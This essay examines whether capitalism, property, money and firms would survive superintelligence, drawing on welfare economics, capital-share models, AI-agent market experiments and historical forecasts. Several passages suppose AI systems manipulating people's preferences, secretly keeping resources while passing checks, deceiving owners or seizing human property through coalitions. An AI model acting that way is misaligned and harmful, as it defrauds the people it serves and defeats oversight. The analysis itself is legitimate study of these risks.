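Even when one person is better at forecasting, giving that person more bread may be unfair. Someone with dementia might predict very poorly, but few people would say her welfare should therefore count for less. An AI could listen more to good forecasters when it estimated the chance of rain and still divide the loaves equally. That would violate Critch's condition, because Ada and Bill would both expect to gain from a bet the AI did not allow. Whether that is a loss depends on whether people benefit from bets that rest on mistaken beliefs.

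Critch's result is more useful before anyone has built a superintelligence. A company and a government might disagree about what will happen but still want to build one together instead of racing. Each would find the deal more attractive if it gained influence whenever its predictions came true. If they built that rule into the machine, it would have to follow it even after learning which of them was right. The machine would then work something like jacob_cannell's market because its builders had agreed to the rule, and their agreement could lead to inequality.

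### When AI can change what people want

The second welfare theorem assumes everyone's preferences are settled before trade begins. Perrier asks what happens to the theorem in a "superintelligent economy", where at least one AI's abilities exceed, by some fixed factor, what governing institutions can check and respond to. In such an economy, an AI might change its own preferences or people's.

Suppose Ada owns all the apples and Bill owns all the oil. They would normally trade at equal prices and each end up with a welfare of 57. But before they trade, Ada's AI persuades Bill to care about apples as much as she does. An apple now costs as much as three units of oil, so Ada owns three quarters of their combined wealth. After trading, she has 75 of each good and Bill has 25 of each.

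By Bill's old tastes, his welfare has fallen from 57 to 25. Even by his new tastes, he would have been better off with the 25 apples and 75 units of oil he would otherwise have bought, which he now values at 33. The market cleared, and the result is efficient by the new tastes, but Bill would have good reason to object. Perrier calls this a manipulation externality. Unlike pollution, it affects the preferences that economists would use to measure the harm.

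Perrier proves that the usual method of supporting an efficient allocation with prices and transfers works in such an economy only if seven conditions hold. One is that nobody manipulates preferences in this way between the transfers and the trade. Another is the standard convexity condition, which is less demanding in a very large population because individual irregularities can average out.

Society also has to decide whose welfare counts. If an AI system may have welfare, an allocation that is efficient for humans alone may not be efficient once the AI counts too. If every agent received an equal transfer, an AI that split itself into a thousand copies could claim a thousand shares. Perrier's theorem therefore requires prices or rules for copying, merging and self-modification whenever those actions would affect the result.

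Some rights may have no price. For example, a person might refuse to give up her right to keep an AI from altering her mind, no matter how many apples she was offered. Perrier calls such a right "non-fungible" and shows that prices and transfers alone cannot secure it, so the law has to protect it directly.

Other conditions concern the AIs. An AI might act on one set of preferences when it bargains with a customer and another when it plans a factory, so society needs a stable rule for deciding which set counts. Institutions also have to be able to tell the intended outcome from one that only looks like it, because otherwise an AI could secretly keep some oil and still pass every check.

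The paper undermines the idea that society could treat fairness and efficiency as separate problems, choosing who gets what and then leaving the rest to prices, because the rules about rights, copying and manipulation would affect both. It does not prove that markets will fail after AGI. Its conditions are necessary for the standard proof, but Perrier leaves open whether another kind of argument could do without them.

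Most of these problems would also affect a planner. A superintelligence that had promised to satisfy everyone's preferences could persuade people to want whatever was easiest to provide. It would also be harder to check than a trading AI, because no rival would have comparable abilities. The paper therefore supports strong limits on manipulation more than it supports replacing markets with a plan.

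### Who wins, and whose aims count

The most doubtful premises in the case for planning are about power and loyalty. Supporters expect a single winner because the first superintelligence might be able to act across the planet very soon, before a second one appears. jacob_cannell doubts that anyone will get so far ahead, because he thinks AI progress is smooth and comes from better hardware and many small innovations. If a simple trick were enough to beat everyone else, other developers would probably have thought of it too.

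The value of a lead depends on how quickly the leader can use it. A three-month lead would be decisive if an AI could take control of the world in a week, but not if the AI needed two years to build enough robots and power stations. Early systems may also be brilliant at some tasks and poor at others, which would give their rivals time to catch up.

Two AIs could merge their aims through a value handshake, forming a single agent without either one winning outright. Before agreeing, each would need to confirm that the program it inspected was the one the other was really running. jacob_cannell suspects that this problem has no practical solution. Perhaps the two AIs could instead build a successor together in a place that both could monitor. Even then, the weights in the successor's goal would probably reflect their bargaining power. If one AI served only Ada, the other served only Bill, and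 their agreement gave Ada's welfare three times the weight of Bill's, she would get 90 apples and half the oil.

The premise that the superintelligence is aligned with everyone is also doubtful, because the people who pay for it may want it to serve them. In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, L Rudolf L (2024) expects AI that replaces labour to entrench those who already have power. The forum post *In Defense of ASI Socialism* proposes moving to socialism before artificial superintelligence (ASI) arrives.

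Leake thinks it would be fine to align a superintelligence with one person or a small group, as long as they wanted everyone's values to be satisfied. Her designs use "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had longer to think. The person whose values the machine used could also hand the decision to somebody wiser or design a better process.

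If a superintelligence served a single owner, even slight concern for each stranger could lead her to share almost everything. If she cared about each of eight billion strangers a thousandth as much as about herself, and welfare were logarithmic in resources, she would keep about one eight-millionth of the total, still a thousand times as much as anyone else. But most people's concern does not grow in proportion to the number of strangers. If her concern for all the others together were a third of her concern for herself, she would keep three quarters of everything.

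Some forum writers suggest that a superintelligence might be aligned in every respect except the distribution of wealth. Others reply that people could ask it to correct that fault. But the people it obeys might be the ones who benefit from the fault.

Even a machine that cared about everyone equally could not satisfy everyone. Leake distinguishes values about the whole cosmos from values about the places where a person would like to live. A planner can give one person a quiet village and another a noisy city, but it cannot satisfy both someone who wants nobody anywhere to eat meat and someone who wants a steak. It would have to choose whose wish counted for more, and people whose wishes counted for less might not consider it aligned.

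Finally, the superintelligence might have instructions to respect existing property. jacob_cannell thinks the powerful AI systems that people actually build are likely to commit in advance to honouring the wealth distribution of their creators. A singleton might then be unwilling to take Ada's apples even if it had the power to, and capitalism could continue.

Whether an aligned superintelligence would need to trade depends on its exact instructions. If it had to preserve only each person's share of total wealth, it could plan production itself and deliver what people would have bought with their shares. If it had to respect ordinary legal ownership, it would have to trade with owners. It would need Ada's consent before using her orchard, for example, and she could refuse or name a price.

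Neither instruction would determine who gets resources that nobody owns yet. Suppose AI and robots eventually make total wealth a thousand times as large as it is today. If everyone received an equal share of the new wealth, all of today's fortunes together would make up a thousandth of the total. If all the new wealth went to the company that built the superintelligence, its shareholders would own nearly everything without taking any of the property people already have.

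## Would property, money and firms survive among many superintelligent systems?

A singleton could divide new wealth according to its instructions. If several superintelligent systems with different aims coexisted, none could impose a plan on the whole economy. They would have to bargain over land, energy and chips, so parts of today's economy might survive.

### Why systems with different aims would trade

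Suppose one system controls 100 units of electric power and wants to prove theorems, while another controls 100 units of chips and wants to model distant galaxies. The useful computing each can do is √(power × chips), so neither can do any alone. If they swap half of what they have, each can do 50 units, even if they disagree about what computing is for.

Trade over time gives superintelligent systems a better reason to use money than the complexity of barter does. A system that delivers power today and wants chips in ten years needs a record of what others owe it. The record is more useful if the system can pass it on as payment, and a debt that circulates as payment is a kind of money. Barter also gets complicated as the number of goods grows. With 1,000 goods, traders have to agree exchange rates for 499,500 pairs, but only 999 prices if one good serves as the common unit. This is a weak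 reason for superintelligent systems to use money, because they could easily keep track of half a million rates and arrange long chains of swaps.

In a 2024 essay on capital after AGI, L Rudolf L likewise expects money to last unless a single AI plans everything, because many separate actors would need prices and even a huge output is finite. But the systems could merge their aims and have nobody to trade with. Even if they traded, they might not use pounds or dollars. People's savings would keep their value only if the systems accepted human currencies or respected people's ownership of shares and land.

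### When money can buy talent

L Rudolf L's main argument assumes that AI does nearly all paid work better and more cheaply than people. Today, rich people often struggle to turn money into results because they need talented people, who are rare, hard to recognise and often unwilling to work on somebody else's project. For example, Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion in 2000, and his rocket company Blue Origin started two years before SpaceX, but SpaceX left it far behind. Once an AI can do the work of a brilliant engineer, anyone who can afford the computers can run a thousand copies of it.

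The same change would take away most people's bargaining power. A state that depends on its workers has reasons to educate them and to fear their strikes. If machines ran the economy and the army, the state would look after people only if its leaders or laws favoured it. People without money would also find it harder to move up in society, since an investment fund could launch hundreds of AI-run companies without a human founder. L Rudolf L therefore expects people's wealth at the time of the transition to permanently determine their social rank.

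Losing influence is a bigger worry than poverty. If American billionaires' wealth doubled about 16 times, giving away 1% of it would provide $500,000 for everyone on Earth. That would take about 16 years if their wealth grew in step with an economy that doubled every year. People could then live very comfortably and still have no influence over what happened to them.

The argument assumes that AI systems are for sale. A system that owned property and worked for itself might turn down a billionaire's offer, as a talented engineer can today.

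Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, doubts that wealth rankings would stay fixed. Voters tolerate large fortunes partly because capitalism makes the economy grow, and they may be less generous towards immortal owners who do no work. A tax that made fortunes grow more slowly than the economy would eventually make everyone equal. Suppose fortunes earn 30% a year, the economy grows by 25%, and the government takes a tenth of each fortune annually. Even if their owners spent nothing, the fortunes would halve relative to the economy in about a decade.

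Alexander considers government intervention fairly likely, but intervention requires a government that still answers to voters and can still collect taxes. L Rudolf L gives reasons to doubt that either condition will hold, and says only about 13% of the world's people live in liberal democracies today.

Upheaval could also create new inequalities. Suppose investments grow a thousandfold in one year and everyone receives a basic income of $50,000. Someone who invests half of it will have $25 million a year later, while a neighbour who spends it all will have only the next payment. Alexander suggests that the widest gaps might eventually be between generations, because people alive today would have had centuries longer to invest than those born later. Space might make such gaps easier to live with, since the galaxy has more than 130 million stars for each of today's billionaires, and an owner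 who wanted settlers would have to offer them good terms. He admits that these scenarios are unprovable science fiction, and they support the claim that the future is open more than the claim that it will be equal.

### Capital that no longer needs workers

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to become more concentrated until wars, taxes or other shocks interrupt the process. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think he was wrong about the past but is probably right about the future. The difference depends on how easily capital can replace labour, which is another elasticity of substitution, σ. In the standard model with a constant σ,

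(capital income) / (labour income) = c × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ),

where K is the amount of capital, L is the amount of labour and c is a constant.

Suppose capital earns a third of all income, and capital per worker then grows a hundredfold. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) is 0.5, capital's share falls to about 0.5%, because extra equipment is of little use without more workers to operate it. If σ is 2, its share rises to about 83%. A review of 2,419 estimates found that capital has not been a close substitute for labour, at least in the United States. When rich people saved more, they lowered the return on capital and raised wages, which limited inequality. Robots would remove that limit because they don't need people to operate them.

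Income would then be distributed much as wealth is. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The highest national income Gini on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

Small differences in saving and investment returns would widen the gaps further. If two families start with equal wealth, and one's grows by 30% a year and the other's by 25%, the first will be about 50 times as rich as the second after a century. Rich people tend to save more, and they can invest in private companies that are closed to small investors. In the United States, private firms' share of corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

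Trammell and Patel conclude that a global, progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. The tax has to be global because capital can move. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. If she earns 5% a year and reinvests all of it in the other country, that country will hold twice as much of her capital as the first after about eight years. At a return of 100% a year, this takes about seven months.

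They also consider a form of market socialism in which the state owns all capital and sends everyone a share of the income, while AI entrepreneurs compete and respond to prices. So private fortunes might disappear even if many AI systems traded with each other.

The economist Brian Albrecht objects in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that labour's share would fall to zero only under extreme conditions. Either machines would have to replace people perfectly in every task, or capital would have to grow without limit. Capital can grow without limit only if each new machine always earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward savers for waiting. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers require a 3% annual return, the hardware must earn more than 33% a year forever.

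That condition is demanding, though the progress that makes old chips obsolete also makes new ones more productive. Whether it holds matters less for inequality than for the theory, because even if labour kept a tenth of all income, the owners of capital would still receive the other nine-tenths.

Albrecht also warns that a tax on capital could hurt workers. If savers insist on 5% after tax, capital taxed at 50% has to earn 10% before tax. Firms will then use less capital, and wages will fall. This is a good reason for caution while most people still live on wages. But workers might receive the tax revenue, and once wages are close to zero, the tax can hardly reduce them further.

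In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz accepts that extreme inequality follows from the essay's assumptions but finds them implausible. They require humans to remain the main owners of capital, keep control of much smarter machines, and have their claims respected even when they own galaxies. He would gladly accept other people owning galaxies if he had a thousand times his present consumption and ageing had ended. He takes more seriously the fear that the rich would use their wealth to gain power.

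### Would stronger systems respect human property?

Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares asserting human property rights against a superintelligence to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card and waving it at the sea. But superintelligent systems would need property rules among themselves. A system that lent chips to a rival would benefit from an institution that could make the rival return them. If the strongest systems took what humans owned, weaker systems might expect to lose their own property next. There could be many weaker systems, because smarter models tend to cost more to run and owners would use cheaper ones for simple jobs.

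This protection would fail if the AIs could agree on an exception. Mowshowitz points out that societies have often seized property from rich but politically weak groups while protecting everyone else's. The fear of setting a precedent would also fade if technology stopped advancing and the strongest systems could foresee every remaining threat to themselves.

A second argument is that fighting uses up more resources than trading. Suppose humans own 10 of the world's 100 units of resources. A coalition of AIs could start a war with a 95% chance of capturing all 10 units, but fighting it would use up 3 of the coalition's own. The coalition would gain 6.5 units on average, so it would prefer any peaceful deal that gave it more than that. Humans would keep only half a unit on average after a war, so they would accept any deal that left them with more. Both sides would therefore prefer a deal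 to war, but the deal would leave humans with only 0.5 to 3.5 of their 10 units.

The losses from war therefore make bargaining likely, but they give little reason to expect respect for existing property. In this example, the coalition would have to lose at least 9.5 units by going to war before humans could safely refuse to give anything up. Theft might involve much smaller losses than war if AIs could alter ownership records, deceive the owners or persuade voters to change the law.

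AIs might also leave people alone because they gain from trading with them. Suppose a robot can assemble 1,000 circuit boards or weed 100 gardens in an hour, while a woman can assemble one board or weed one garden. The robot's owner gives up ten boards for each garden the robot weeds, while the woman gives up only one. If robots are in short supply, both gain when she weeds a garden in exchange for five boards. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it works even if the robot is better at everything.

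Having work doesn't guarantee a human gardener a living. Suppose a robot costs £1 an hour to own and run, and can weed 100 gardens in that time. If owners can build as many robots as they like, competition will push the price of weeding a garden down to about 1p. A gardener who weeds one garden an hour will then earn about 1p an hour, and her food may cost 50p. She could earn more if the law limited the number of robots or if enough customers preferred human gardeners, but those customers would need incomes of their own.

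People could live on their property instead, as long as they kept it. If the law let AIs own property too, humans could lose most of their share of the world's wealth without theft. If AIs started with 1% of all capital and increased it by 30% a year, while humans spent more and increased theirs by 25%, the AIs would own half of all capital after about 117 years. Humans would be far richer than today, unless the AIs had bid up the price of land and energy faster than human wealth grew. Either way, humans would have lost their position, much as some landed aristocrats did.

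Human property would be safest if the most powerful systems were loyal to many different people. Each owner's systems could then protect her from the others. People without such a system would depend on the law, or on the generosity of those who had one.

### What cheap bargaining would do to firms

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if markets coordinate people so well. A bakery could hire a different baker and driver every morning, but its owner would have to find them, agree a price, write contracts and check the work. Employing them avoids many of these transaction costs. Firms have their own costs, such as supervision and idle staff, so they grow only until doing one more task themselves would cost as much as buying it from outside.

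Suppose the bakery's deliveries cost at least £100 a day. Using its own van adds £30 for supervision and idle time, while using outside drivers would add £40 for finding and checking them, so the bakery keeps the van. If AI agents cut the £40 to £2, the bakery should sell the van. But if AI also cuts the £30 to £1, the bakery should keep it. Lower bargaining costs therefore favour smaller firms only if dealing with outsiders becomes cheaper than managing the work internally.

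Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to lower transaction costs dramatically. An agent can compare hundreds of sellers at once and keep negotiating long after a human would have given up. It could start bargaining over a summer rental more than a year ahead. Agents could also make it practical to use better methods of matching people, such as workers with employers. In one method, workers apply to their favourite employers, who provisionally keep the best applicants and reject the rest. Rejected workers then apply to their next choices. This works well but requires everyone to rank many options, which an agent could do for them.

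If applicants' agents can each easily send a thousand tailored letters, employers will struggle to tell who really wants the job. Markets may then have to make some actions expensive again. Cloudflare, a company that manages internet traffic, already lets websites charge AI agents for reading their pages. In slides for a talk on the paper, Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) also mention Kurt Vonnegut's essay about buying envelopes, as a reminder that some people enjoy the errands an agent would spare them.

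Shahidi and colleagues set superintelligence aside. Among superintelligent systems, the size of firms might depend mainly on which systems shared the same aims. A million copies with the same aims would have no reason to haggle, so they could work together as a single firm. Systems with different aims would still have reasons to mislead each other, as Anna and Ben did over the boat, and communicating faster would not remove those reasons. People would still need some legal body to own the machines, raise money and be liable for harm, so a company might survive as a legal entity with no staff.

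### Markets and shops run by AI agents

Experiments with today's far weaker agents give a first idea of how such markets might work. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market in which language models acted for 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer might want a certain dish, outdoor seating and live music. A meal that met every requirement was worth twice its usual price, and any other was worth nothing. If the usual price was $11, an agent that found the right meal for $10 scored 12, and one that paid $10 for the wrong meal scored −10.

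When the researchers gave each agent the three best matches, agents running GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Agents that had to search for themselves did worse, and longer lists of results made their choices worse still. With 100 results instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

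All the models also tended to accept the first offer they received, which gave speed an advantage of 10 to 30 times over quality. Agents like these would push firms to reply faster instead of offering the better value that Shahidi and colleagues hope for. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well have overcome the problem.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents bought and sold real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees, who each had $100 to spend. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, without asking the employees for approval. In parallel trials, some people were represented, without knowing it, by a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. The average price was about $20, and for the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65 in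 one trial, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38 in another.

People hardly noticed the difference. They rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed trials, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. The participants were volunteers from one company, and the stakes were small. Still, the experiment suggests how humans could lose wealth to stronger systems through trades they freely accept and consider fair.

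AI systems have found it harder to run a business than to haggle. In 2025 Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small office shop. It had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, according to the instructions quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*. It lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a loss.

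According to Anthropic's report on the second phase of *Project Vend* (2025), newer models and better tools largely ended the loss-making weeks, and the business expanded to New York and London. Making the shopkeeping agent check costs and delivery times before quoting a price helped a lot. Anthropic also gave it an AI boss, which cut discounts by about 80% but approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. The two ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses. An employee had to stop both from agreeing to a contract for onions at a fixed future price, which US law has banned since 1958. Adding a separate agent to design T-shirts and hats worked better, because it had a distinct job.

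Andon Labs later signed a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop and handed it to an agent called Luna (PYMNTS, *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*). Luna hires staff, chooses stock and sets prices (Axios, *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026). It ordered too many candles, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Willison (2026) relays in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that another agent bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove. These mistakes show the limits of agents in early 2026, and better models may soon stop making them. People still did the physical work in all these businesses, and a human company signed the San Francisco lease.

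### Owning shares without controlling the company

If people are to live on capital in a world run by AI, shares in AI companies are an obvious thing to own, but they may give their owners little control. Anthropic plans to sell shares to the public, and its October filing creates five classes of common stock but offers only one for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

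Each public share carries one vote, but the seven co-founders will have 50.1% of the voting power through a single special share, which belongs to a company called Founder LLC (Wise, *Anthropic IPO Live*, 2026). Even an investor who bought every other share could not outvote them on general matters. A separate trust elects a majority of the board, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), which adds that the arrangement could protect long-term research from investors who want quick profits.

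According to Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and it will run the company only once enough founders have left.

Trammell and Patel want to spread the ownership of capital so that both income and power are widely shared. Giving every citizen shares like these would spread the income but leave the founders in control of the company. Their votes would give them control over a superintelligence only if it obeyed the company.

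## What does the long history of capitalism tell us?

People were predicting the end of capitalism long before anyone built an AI, but it has survived mechanisation, electricity, two world wars, the Great Depression and computers. Readers can reasonably ask why the forecast that superintelligence will make shares and money obsolete should be more accurate than the earlier ones.

Capitalism survived partly because people changed it. American courts broke up the oil company Standard Oil in 1911, and most rich countries built welfare states during the twentieth century. Goldstein and Salib argue that nobody could have predicted the details. Nobody in the nineteenth century, for example, could have imagined that coal mining jobs would give way to jobs for ultrasound technicians. If they are right, our inability to imagine how capitalism would adapt to superintelligence is only weak evidence that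 it would not.

### Marx, Keynes and Schumpeter

Marx, in *Capital Volume One* (1867), expected competition to destroy capitalism. Large firms would ruin small ones ("One capitalist always kills many"), so ownership would pass into fewer and fewer hands. Workers would grow poorer, but the factories would bring them together and teach them discipline and organisation. Eventually they would revolt and take over the factories. Marx thought this takeover would be much quicker than the rise of capitalism, because the mass of the people would be taking property from a few owners instead of the other way round.

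Many firms did become huge, but Goldstein and Salib note that wages are now far higher than in Marx's time, inequality is lower and more people share political power. Communists took power in Russia and China, which were mostly farming countries, rather than in the most industrial ones, where Marx's argument should have applied first. Schumpeter, in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), called the prediction of ever-growing misery untenable and added that capitalism would not necessarily break down even if it were true.

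Goldstein and Salib argue that Marx identified real dangers but missed how liberal institutions would respond to them. They cite a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which the rich give the poor the vote to prevent a revolution. Suppose the poor receive £20 of every £100 a country produces, and a revolution would give them £35 on average, allowing for the damage and the chance of defeat. The rich could offer them another £20 a year. But if a revolt is possible in only one year out of five, the poor will expect to get the money only in those years. That would raise their average income to just £24, so they would do better to revolt while they can. With the vote, they can keep the transfer every year and receive £40, so they no longer gain from revolution.

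John Maynard Keynes expected a gentler change. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he predicted that living standards in the richer countries would rise four- to eightfold in a century, which requires only 1.4% to 2.1% annual growth. He distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which they feel only because meeting those needs puts them above others. He thought that once people had met their absolute needs, they would choose leisure over more goods. They might work fifteen hours a week and come to regard the love of money for its own sake as a kind of illness. He did not predict the abolition of private property, and he thought greed would remain useful for at least another hundred years.

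Bibow (2024), in *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren*, finds that the richer countries are on track to reach or exceed the output Keynes predicted for 2030. The fifteen-hour week he also predicted has not arrived. According to Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost*, working hours stopped falling in the 1980s, and the well-off have taken most of the productivity gains since then. Keynes himself conceded that relative needs may be insatiable. He was roughly right about output but wrong about how people would respond to it, which is a reason to doubt Musk's prediction that abundance will make money irrelevant.

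Schumpeter predicted that capitalism's successes would destroy it, whereas Marx thought its enemies would, according to Econlib's *Joseph Alois Schumpeter*. In *Capitalism, Socialism, and Democracy*, Schumpeter argued that big firms would make innovation routine, turning entrepreneurs into bureaucrats and shrinking profits. Business owners would lose their attachment to property, as well as the monarchs and aristocrats who had protected them. Disenchanted intellectuals would turn the public against private enterprise, and socialism would follow.

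For some decades Schumpeter seemed partly right. Britain nationalised its coal mines and railways after the Second World War, and other countries did much the same. But from the 1980s many governments sold their state-owned firms, and the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Large companies set up research departments, yet individual founders kept building huge new companies such as Amazon and Google. Schumpeter regarded a century as a short time for such changes, so his forecast arguably has until 2042. His claim that innovation would become routine may yet prove correct, because an AI that could invent things to order would make it far more routine than any corporate laboratory has.

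### Mason's wargame

Such forecasts have continued. Villarreal (2026), in *Marxism in the Age of AI*, expects artificial general intelligence to bring a new phase of class struggle and "a new economic logic", although he also thinks there is an AI bubble. The British journalist Paul Mason predicted in 2015 that digital networks could allow a gradual move beyond capitalism. He expected wages to stop depending on hours worked, intellectual property to disappear and non-profit organisations to spread. Eleven years later, most workers still depend on wages and intellectual property still exists. Mason now describes Anthropic's business model as an attempt to monopolise all the information humanity has produced.

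In *Will AI kill capitalism?*, Mason (2026) returned to the question in November with a wargame about Britain. Its five factions are the state, established companies such as Tesco and the high-street banks, workers, the American AI giants, and China. Over six electoral cycles between now and 2060, each faction can try anything from peaceful coexistence to a mass strike against AI or a ban on companies owning it. The factions bear grudges and remember which tactics failed. If support for democratic, centrist government falls below 40%, the state has to ally with either the established companies or the American giants to avoid running out of money.

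Mason played the game with people and also ran it tens of thousands of times as a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a model with different random values and counts the outcomes. No starting values he tried produced a stable capitalism by 2060. Where the state stayed democratic, it nearly always sided with British business and workers against the American companies, which left Britain with second-rate AI and lower productivity. In many runs, Britain became post-capitalist.

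Running a model many times makes its results more precise but does not correct its assumptions. If a programmer wrongly assumes that a coin lands heads 70% of the time, a million simulated tosses will produce about 70% heads. Mason used variables similar to those in Anthropic's economic scenarios, and in the most extreme of these the US economy grows by 15% while unemployment reaches 11% by 2030. With changes that large and five factions fighting over the gains, instability is not surprising. But instability falls far short of the end of capitalism, which survived the upheavals of 1914 to 1945. We could test the game by starting it in 1900, with electricity in place of AI. If it could not produce a stable capitalism from there, we should not put much weight on its result for 2060.

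The many failed forecasts of capitalism's end are a good reason to be sceptical of new ones, but not as good as their number suggests. Predictions that it would end before now would have failed whether it ended in 2050 or lasted forever. It matters more why each forecast failed, and whether the same reason would still apply in a world with superintelligence.

### Turning age into a forecast

The argument that capitalism will last because it has lasted can be made into a calculation. Suppose we are observing it at a random point in its life. There is then a 50% chance that we are in the first half, in which case it will last at least as long again. More generally, something of age T will last at least t more years if no more than T/(T + t) of its life has passed. At a random point, the chance of that is

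T / (T + t).

If capitalism began with the Industrial Revolution, it is about 250 years old and has an 83% chance of lasting another 50 years. Keynes dated the modern accumulation of capital from the sixteenth century. If capitalism began then, it is about 500 years old and the chance is 91%.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published this rule in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993) and used it to estimate how long humanity will last. He usually gives a 95% confidence range for the remaining lifetime, from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times it. In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (2007), Gott checked the rule against the 313 heads of state and government in power on the day his first paper appeared. The range was right in 295 of the 312 cases he counted as decided, or about 94.6%. But a range that is usually right can still be too wide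 to be of much use. For capitalism at age 250, it runs from about six more years to 9,750.

The physicist Carlton Caves tried to get Gott to bet on the rule. In *Predicting future duration from present age*, Caves (2008) describes collecting the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department and picking out the six that were over ten years old. The rule gave each of these dogs an even chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered to bet $1,000 per dog that it would not, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Gott refused, and all six dogs died before their ages had doubled. Gott argues that the rule works for a dog chosen at random, and that the oldest dogs in a group are special by definition. Caves agrees that it works for a random dog whose age we do not know, but then it cannot predict how long any particular dog has left.

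Once we know something's age, the chance that it lasts t more years is

(share of such things that last at least T + t years) / (share that last at least T years).

Suppose half of all dogs reach the age of 12 and one in a thousand reaches 24. A 12-year-old dog then has a 0.2% chance of doubling its age, but Gott's rule would put the chance at 50%. The rule is right only if the share of survivors halves whenever the age doubles. There have been too few economic systems to know whether this is true of them.

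Caves recommends the rule only for things with no known timescale, and says current information is usually more useful than age. Gott would not use it at a wedding, since the guests have come specifically to see the marriage begin. He also accepts that extra facts can improve an estimate. In May 1993 the rule predicted that President Clinton would spend between 3 and 4,953 more days in office. Term limits and the records of earlier presidents narrowed this range to between 226 and 2,796 days, and he left office after 2,795.

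News of a change can make age almost irrelevant to predicting how long something will last. By Gott's rule, a café that has been open for twenty years has a 95% chance of lasting another year, but that estimate is not much help if the landlord has just sold the building to a developer who plans to demolish it in March. Superintelligence is less certain than a demolition date, but we can allow for it in a similar way. Suppose there is an 80% chance that it arrives within 50 years, and that Gott's rule holds if it does not. The table shows the chance that capitalism still exists in 50 years.

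| Chance that superintelligence arrives within 50 years | Chance that capitalism survives the 50 years if it does | Overall chance at age 250 | Overall chance at age 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | not needed | 83% | 91% |
| 80% | 90% | 89% | 90% |
| 80% | 50% | 57% | 58% |
| 80% | 10% | 25% | 26% |

When superintelligence is likely, doubling capitalism's age changes the answer by only one or two points. The answer depends almost entirely on whether capitalism would survive the arrival of superintelligence, which the rule can't be used to estimate.

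One can also use the rule to argue that AI will not replace human labour. People have always worked for their living, and Gott estimates that people have existed for 200,000 years. By his rule, an economy that depends on human labour has about a 99.98% chance of lasting another 50 years. Anyone who rejects that figure because of recent progress in AI has to treat the figures for capitalism with similar caution.

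### The landowners who missed the boom

Even if capitalism is 500 years old, it has existed for only 0.25% of human history. In much of Europe, it replaced a system in which a small class of landowners held most of the wealth and ran the government.

These landowners lost their dominant position over the one or two centuries after the Industrial Revolution began, in many countries without a political revolution. They had seemed well placed to profit from industrialization, because canals, railways and factories needed a lot of capital and they owned most of it.

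One reason is that the most valuable kind of capital changed. Factories earned more than fields, and industrialists could expand them much faster. A landowner could have sold some fields and invested in industry, but much of the growth came from firms that did not exist yet. Many founders also needed little outside money, because they could start with a small loan and build the next mill with profits from the first. Landowners who rented out factory sites usually had to compete with each other, and knew less than their tenants about what a factory could earn, so much of the gain went to the tenants.

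Owners can lose their position this way even while they get richer. Suppose landowners hold 80% of a country's wealth and receive 30% of all new wealth. By the time the country is ten times as rich, the landowners will be more than four times as rich, but their share will have fallen to 35%. Today's shareholders could lose share to property-owning AIs in the same way.

The decline of the aristocracy is better evidence that owners can change than that private ownership can disappear. Most land stayed in private hands, and some families kept great fortunes, such as the Grosvenors, who still own much of Mayfair and Belgravia in London. But the old order also depended on inherited rank and legal privilege, and these mattered less once people could get rich without land. A new source of wealth can therefore end an economic order even if nobody tries to abolish it.

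### Confiscated fortunes and missing stock markets

Other owners lost their property by force. French revolutionaries abolished feudal dues and confiscated the estates of nobles who fled, although many families later recovered some of their land. The Bolsheviks abolished private ownership of land in Russia in 1917, and soon took over the banks and refused to pay the old government's debts. After the Communists won power in China in 1949, they divided up landlords' estates and, by the late 1950s, had taken over almost all private industry. War and the collapse of governments contributed much more to these losses than new machines did.

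Markets later returned to both Russia and China, and Shanghai's stock exchange reopened in 1990. That supports the view that capitalism is hard to get rid of, but the new shares mostly went to people other than the earlier investors. Someone deciding whether to save for a world with superintelligence therefore needs to know whether her own claims will survive, as well as whether there will still be a stock market.

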